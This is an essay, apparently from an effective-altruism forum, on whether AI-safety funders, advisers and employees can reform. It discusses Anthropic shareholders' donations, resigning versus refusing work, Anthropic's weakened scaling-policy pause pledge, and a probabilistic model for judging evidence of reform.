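These reforms were mainly responses to fraud and weak oversight, and hardly any dealt with the speed of AI development. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the ecosystem can give up practices that help AI companies. Most also required no sacrifice from the largest donors. The best precedent for giving up such practices is still the change to 80,000 Hours' job board.

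### Anthropic's money

Anthropic's shareholders may soon have far more to give than the ecosystem's current donors, and some of the groups they might support assess Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, then let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. By June the valuation was $965 billion and the company had submitted a confidential filing for a stock-market listing, according to Fortune (2026). Such a filing lets regulators examine a company's accounts before the public sees them, and the company can still withdraw. In late August, Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion.

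All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An estimate on EA's forum valued those pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion. If the founders' share of the company has stayed the same, their pledges were worth about $96 billion at the June valuation and would be worth about $199 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Moskovitz and Tuna had given a little over $4 billion by late 2025.

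Much of the new money will go elsewhere. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo describes philanthropies already talking to potential donors at AI companies, and thinks wild animals could benefit. But even 2% of $96 billion, spread over ten years, would be about $190 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team spent in 2025.

The donors could weaken criticism of Anthropic without threatening anybody, by giving more to the evaluators they like. Suppose two evaluators each start with $5 million a year. Shareholders like the one that works closely with the company, so its budget grows by 40% a year, while its harsher rival's grows by 10%. After five years the first has about $27 million a year and the second about $8 million. Neither has changed its opinions, but the friendlier one's share of their combined budget has risen from half to more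 than three-quarters. Its director may also notice that the donors prefer friendlier reports.

The bias may be smaller than this, since drug company employees give to groups that criticize drug companies, some Anthropic employees criticize Anthropic, and Amodei himself called for outside evaluators. But the people who will decide on these gifts share an employer, friends, sources of information and often financial advisers, so they are likely to err in the same direction. Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money before the mission, and Fore says Anthropic now asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. An evaluator should have the same concern about donors who own that stock.

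No common rule seems to cover such gifts. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that policy alone doesn't stop an engineer from giving shares. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away their own Anthropic stake, so they no longer gain from it personally, but a charity that keeps such shares has a budget that rises and falls with Anthropic's valuation.

A cap on how much an evaluator accepts from any one company's shareholders would help. With a budget of $20 million and a cap of 10%, an evaluator could lose all the donors from one company and still do nearly all its work. But a strict cap would make it turn down money that could pay for more testing. Donors could solve more of the problem by giving an endowment. A gift of $400 million, invested outside AI and spent at 5% a year, would provide $20 million a year indefinitely, and nobody at Anthropic could take it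 back after a bad report. That is about 0.4% of what the founders' pledges were worth in June. The donors would have to sell the shares before making the gift and could have no say in choosing the evaluator's directors. Even with an endowment, the evaluator would depend on Anthropic for access to its models, and its staff might hope to work there.

Donors who want less conflict of interest could also support work that companies have less reason to like. One writer on EA's forum argues that technical safety research now has plenty of money while groups that lobby for regulation are short of it, and that individual donors should give to those groups.

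### Stay and refuse, or resign?

Employees can push for reform from inside a company or leave and criticize it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. Soon afterwards, on 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of receiving any shares, and that his post had over 115 million views within days. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he also criticized.

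That week a post on LessWrong urged worried employees to refuse harmful work and let the company fire them, rather than resign in protest. It argued that colleagues and investors would think badly of managers who fired a respected researcher for a moral objection, so the managers might negotiate. If they did, other employees would learn that they could refuse too. An employee who stayed also couldn't be replaced by someone with fewer scruples. If the whole company was doing harm, the post recommended refusing all work until the company stopped its training runs.

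Habryka replied that the companies probably wouldn't fire an objector right away. They have plenty of money, so they could give him a harmless job and wait for a mistake that justified dismissing him. Someone who resigns chooses the moment and the reason. Another critic said that outsiders can easily verify that someone has resigned, but not that someone who stayed is declining bad projects, and that staying is also much easier to rationalize. A safety researcher may also never get an obviously unethical assignment to refuse, since the work that helps the company most may look like ordinary safety research.

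Coxon's case gives the critics some support, because his resignation drew useful statements from people who stayed. Nolan reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who helps lead alignment research there, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But one commenter said Coxon had arranged newspaper coverage in advance, and warned that someone who quit without doing so shouldn't expect the same attention.

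Most departures are much quieter. Someone who has talked to many former AI company employees says that most left because they found the work unpleasant or thought they could do better research elsewhere, and have not directly criticized their old employers. They give up their influence inside the company without gaining much outside it. One defender of staying at AI companies feared that a campaign for resignations might slow AI by 1% while making the industry 10% less aware of the risks. He invented those figures, but the danger is real if only the careful people leave.

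Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling's research offers a rough comparison. They studied how people inside institutions such as courts and armies respond when elected leaders weaken democracy. Insiders who refused to cooperate succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those who protested verbally. Campaigns that relied on quiet outreach moved an institution towards democracy about 39% of the time, while those that relied on pressure did worse than no campaign at all. There were few cases, and people may refuse mainly when they already expect to win. AI companies also differ from governments, though in most of these cases the insiders, like AI researchers, risked their careers and friendships more than their safety.

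Whether people act together seems to matter more than whether they stay or leave. Clark (2022) studied the first Trump administration, from which more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle, many of them together. She concludes that the power of joint action is clearest when several powerful officials threaten to resign together to prevent an abuse. OpenAI's employees used such a threat to bring Altman back in 2023, but a smaller group of essential researchers could use one to demand a safety measure.

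A worried employee should therefore start by finding out who else would refuse. Someone with rare skills and like-minded colleagues can do more by joining them in refusing particular work. Someone managers can easily sideline, or who notices the job changing their beliefs, has more reason to leave and say why. Commenters also suggested forming a union and secretly slowing down the work. A union could protect people who refuse, but secret slowdowns are a bad idea because if managers suspected that safety researchers were saboteurs, they would stop trusting the honest ones.

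### When to choose reform

A donor deciding between reform and closure can compare the two with a simple rule. Let zero stand for a world in which the institution had disappeared without disruption. Successful reform is worth R, failed reform costs H because the institution goes on doing harm, and closure is worth C. If p is the chance that reform succeeds, reform is the better choice when

p × R − (1 − p) × H > C

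which is the same as

p > (C + H) / (R + H)

Suppose R is 3, H is 2 and C is 0. Reform then needs a better than 40% chance of success, since 2 / 5 = 0.4. If closing the institution would destroy half a unit of good work, C is −0.5 and the threshold falls to 30%. If the staff and money would move to something better, C might be 1, and the threshold would rise to 60%.

Delay makes reform less attractive. If the institution does another half a unit of harm before it is clear whether reform works, R falls to 2.5 and H rises to 2.5. With C at 0, the required chance then rises from 40% to 50%. Waiting is more dangerous if powerful AI is close. Christiano puts the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, so a reform that takes three years could come too late to help.

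A deadline can greatly lower the chance of success that reform needs to be worth trying. The 40% figure assumes that a failed reform leaves the institution open for good. Suppose instead that the donor gives the institution a year to reform and closes it if nothing has changed. A failed reform then loses only 0.5. Even if the delay also reduces R to 2.5, reform needs only about a 17% chance of success. This low threshold is the strongest argument for trying reform first.

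Whether the rule favors closure depends on the institution. An evaluator that already does more good than harm has little or no H, so closing it makes no sense even if its managers reject every proposed reform. An adviser that sends many engineers to frontier companies might have a large H and need a good chance of changing to justify keeping it open. The 17% figure also depends on someone being willing to close the institution. Donors are better placed to do that than managers, who will have spent the year reporting that the reform is going well.

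## What evidence would show whether reform can work?

A donor who gives an institution a year to change has to decide at the start what would count as change. The donor could look at whether the institution can adopt a new rule, whether it will keep the rule when that means losing money or influence, and whether keeping it will change how AI develops. Success on one of these doesn't imply success on the next. 80,000 Hours showed in 2024 that it could stop listing most OpenAI jobs, but nobody has shown that OpenAI hired fewer engineers as a result.

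Few of the ecosystem's institutions have had to keep a rule when doing so would seriously hurt them. Anthropic has. It isn't one of those institutions, but it took their money, recruits and goodwill. It has twice moved away from something its supporters thought it had promised, and their response shows how well they can hold a powerful ally to its word.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

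Critics have not produced a written promise by Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. The nearest thing is a March 2023 statement of its views, in which Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

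Dario Amodei seems to have gone further in private. He left Moskovitz with the impression that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. Branwen, who talked to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones. Hubinger never got that impression before he joined the company. He thought the plan was to consider each release carefully. But a pitch to commercial investors that leaked in April 2023 described a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available.

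In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and said its largest version beat competing models on most standard tests. Forum writers argued about whether this was a "meaningful" advance, since the newest GPT-4 did better on some tests. They also argued about whether Amodei had misled people. He might have spoken loosely, been deliberately vague, or changed his mind after ChatGPT intensified the race. One defender doubted anyone would invest billions in a company that promised to sell inferior products. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, which is a good reason not to rely on promises made in private conversation.

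Hubinger told people who felt misled about the frontier at the time that Anthropic's strategy had become clearer, because it now had a written safety policy and would scale up only within that policy's limits. Two years later, Anthropic weakened that commitment too.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outpaces safety.

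The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reports that a board member compared the old rule to tying oneself to the mast.

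Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It will delay if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the second promise no longer applies if even one such competitor can't make a strong case. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time.

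In return, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. It promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have an outside party check each year whether it had followed its own procedures. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review a risk report if it covers the most capable models and the public version leaves out important information. These reforms are useful because they make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust that appoints some of the board's members, and Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July.

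Anthropic conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, pausing alone while others pressed ahead. It therefore gave up the pledge before the pledge had put it at any disadvantage. This casts more doubt on its willingness to keep rules that hurt it than if it had paused once, suffered for it and then reconsidered.

Anthropic's conduct since then has been better than the new policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei described steps that the company had taken voluntarily. One was to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the companies closely, quotes that passage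 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it disappoints him.

The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes put itself at a disadvantage when no rule requires it to, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's claim that stopping alone helps nobody. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long. If a competitor three months behind keeps working for those six weeks, it halves the gap, and the most advanced model in the world arrives at most six weeks later than it otherwise would have.

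### Who made Anthropic pay?

The funders' response did Anthropic very little harm. Moskovitz disclosed what he had understood from Amodei, which helped others judge the company. He and Tuna gave away their shares, but this took no money from Anthropic. Tallinn has said it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI would invest in it, at least if investors should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. He said he was open to improving his policy.

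80,000 Hours kept recommending Anthropic after the argument over Claude 3, though it had restricted OpenAI's listings. It could reasonably have thought Anthropic was the better employer. But if an adviser compares each company only with a worse one, the better company can lower its standards a lot before the adviser objects.

Forum writers did the most to establish what had happened. They collected the conflicting accounts, asked Anthropic to say plainly whether it meant to push the frontier, and criticised replies that dwelt on the lack of an explicit promise. One writer later argued that engineers should treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI company in a race. When a reader asked Branwen whether he would still share ideas with Anthropic that might make AI more capable, he said he would probably stop for a while, though he thought the company hardly needed his ideas.

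Similar complaints followed the change of February 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Investors were less troubled, since Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and June. By this test, the ecosystem is quite good at noticing when an ally changes its policy but has done little to impose consequences for it.

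### Has anyone resigned over it?

In *What just happened?*, Ngo complained that nobody had publicly resigned from Anthropic over its push to the frontier. He took this as a sign that staff had gradually got used to the change.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had already resigned publicly. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported in February that he said his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most" and that he mentioned bioterrorism and other dangers. He left about two weeks before the new safety policy took effect, and his reasons were broader than the company's position at the frontier, so his resignation isn't a clear counterexample.

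Coxon's resignation in September comes closer. He objected to the race, and Nolan reports him saying that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". But he had joined only that spring, after Anthropic had made both changes, so he can't have been reacting to a broken promise that had kept him at the company. Ngo's claim therefore holds if read narrowly. His suggestion that employees no longer notice the danger looks weaker, because Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at the company, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

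Departures have become more common since then. By October, Mowshowitz was describing a growing group of people who had left AI companies in protest, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. One of them was David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a different culture but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

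### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty delays their leaving, which gives complaints time to work, but managers listen more carefully to people who might leave.

Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railway served its customers badly even though it competed with lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the railway could count on public money, so it faced little pressure from either complaints or lost fares. Similarly, an AI company with eager investors can lose its most worried researchers and face little pressure to change.

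Hirschman also saw why people stay too long. Someone who stops using a railway can forget about it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. The official may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and the worse things get, the more necessary staying seems. Hirschman thought this had happened to American officials who opposed the Vietnam War. Their superiors could treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and could therefore discount. The frankness of Hubinger and Marks might be effective voice, or it might be dissent that Anthropic expects and discounts. If Anthropic changed a plan because of something they said, that would be good evidence that their frankness was effective.

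Amodei combines exit with voice by asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. The companies then learn why they were turned down, which they wouldn't learn from a silent departure, and Amodei says they take more interest in the practice as a result.

The comparison has limits. Most people in the ecosystem are neither customers nor employees of Anthropic, so they have little to withdraw. In an ordinary market, customers who move to a competitor push the first company to improve, but the researchers who left OpenAI to start Anthropic added another company to the race. Answering customers' complaints also makes a railway better, whereas an AI company could answer every complaint from its customers and still build something dangerous.

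### Do other professions reform themselves?

Research on other fields suggests that adopting a rule is very weak evidence of change unless somebody checks that it is followed. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that Responsible Care's members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members did. The programme then had no explicit penalties, so a company could gain a better reputation by joining while doing little to improve its performance.

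Medicine offers a more hopeful example. Around 2000, researchers running large clinical trials began to declare in a public register which result they would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by one American health institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment helped, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. They thought registration probably explained much of the change, because researchers could no longer search their data for a favourable result and present it as the one they had planned to measure. Other changes in research may have contributed.

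Even with registration, reporting rules need enforcing. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals that had endorsed a standard for reporting results. They found enough discrepancies in 58 of the trials to send correction letters, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

Disclosure is easier for charities because donors seem to reward it. Erica Harris and Daniel Neely (2021) found that American charities with a transparency seal averaged 53% more in contributions a year later than charities without one. Well-run charities may be more likely both to earn seals and to attract money. Still, if disclosure tends to bring in money, publishing more doesn't show that an institution would keep a rule that loses it money.

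These comparisons hold best for the first two questions. Regulators can measure a factory's emissions, and a trial has a declared outcome, but nobody can directly measure how much a grant-maker's conduct speeds up AI.

### Thirty-nine votes

Some defenders think reform is likely because ordinary effective altruists already want it. A user of EA's forum tested part of this claim with a 39-vote poll on what to do about AGI.

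| Preferred policy | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate in a safe US company | 5% | 2 |

Of the 39, 23 (59%) wanted a ban or some kind of pause, and only two wanted to go faster. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 15 points, and this one was not random, because people who care strongly about a pause are more likely to vote in a poll about one. A critic noted that no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy, CEA or 80,000 Hours had taken part. The poll is decent evidence that some active forum users are more cautious than the institutions' critics assume, but it can't show what the people who control the money want or what they would give up to get it.

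### Signs to look for by the end of 2027

A donor could learn more from actions, provided that somebody lists them now and checks on a fixed date whether they happened. Four actions would be informative if they happened before 31 December 2027.

| What to look for | How an institution could fake it | What would make it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| A funder or evaluator declines a donation because of a conflict of interest | Refusing a trivial gift, or taking the same money through another charity | The gift was worth at least a tenth of its budget, and its accounts show no replacement from the same donors |
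| A critic of a major AI company keeps their funding | Renewing a mild critic, or steering a harsh one towards other subjects | The company disputed the criticism, and the funder renewed the grant afterwards without new limits |
| A published retrospective leads to a changed grant | Blaming former staff, or citing a grant that was ending anyway | The funder names the mistake first, then moves money it would otherwise have spent |
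| A career adviser withdraws a recommendation | Waiting until everybody else has turned against the employer, or recommending it privately | The employer is still popular, and the adviser reports how many people it sends there |

Anthropic's shareholders are expected to donate large sums, so evaluators will soon have real offers to refuse. This makes the donation test especially useful. Whether a funder keeps supporting a critic is the hardest test to judge from outside. A funder can always find a respectable reason to drop someone, and critics who expect to lose their grants may soften their work without being threatened. Renewing one well-known critic's grant would therefore be weaker evidence than renewing the grants of several obscure critics.

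By these standards, 80,000 Hours' 2024 decision about OpenAI was a partial success. The organization gave something up, but only after others had turned against OpenAI. Withdrawing a recommendation of Anthropic while most effective altruists still admired the company would have been stronger evidence that reform can work, whether or not it was the right decision.

### How far a sign should move an estimate

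Suppose a donor starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that reform is feasible, meaning that the institutions can adopt costly rules and keep them. Suppose also that a costly reform is 60% likely by the deadline if reform is feasible, and 20% likely if it isn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, reform would be feasible in 300, and 180 of those would produce a costly reform. Of the other 700, 140 would produce one anyway, through luck or outside pressure. If the donor sees a costly reform, the estimate should rise to

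180 / (180 + 140) = 56%

If the deadline passes without one, 120 of the feasible cases and 560 of the others remain, and the estimate should fall to

120 / (120 + 560) = 18%

An easy reform is weak evidence that an institution can be reformed. If an institution would publish a new conflict-of-interest policy 90% of the time when reform is feasible and 80% of the time when it isn't, seeing the policy raises the estimated probability that reform is feasible from 30% to only about 33%. The possibility of faking also weakens the evidence from a difficult reform. If an unreformed institution could stage what looks like one 40% of the time instead of 20%, seeing it raises the estimate to 39% instead of 56%.

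A second costly reform would raise the donor's estimate from 56% to about 79%, but only if it were independent of the first. If a single scandal led two funders to refuse the same company's money, the donor should count that as little more than one reform. Someone who thinks the mild response to Anthropic already shows that the ecosystem avoids costly action should start below 30%, but shouldn't count that response again at the deadline.

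These estimates don't measure whether reform would change the course of AI. Suppose 1,000 qualified engineers apply for 100 jobs at a frontier company, and a career adviser's withdrawal removes 50 of the applicants. The adviser has followed a rule that was hard to keep, but the company still fills every job. If a feasible reform had a one in five chance of changing what any frontier company does, a donor who had raised the first estimate to 56% should put the chance of such a change at only 11%. To raise that figure, the donor would need evidence from the companies, such as jobs they couldn't fill, a training run they postponed because of an evaluator's report, or a plan they dropped because staff refused to carry it out.
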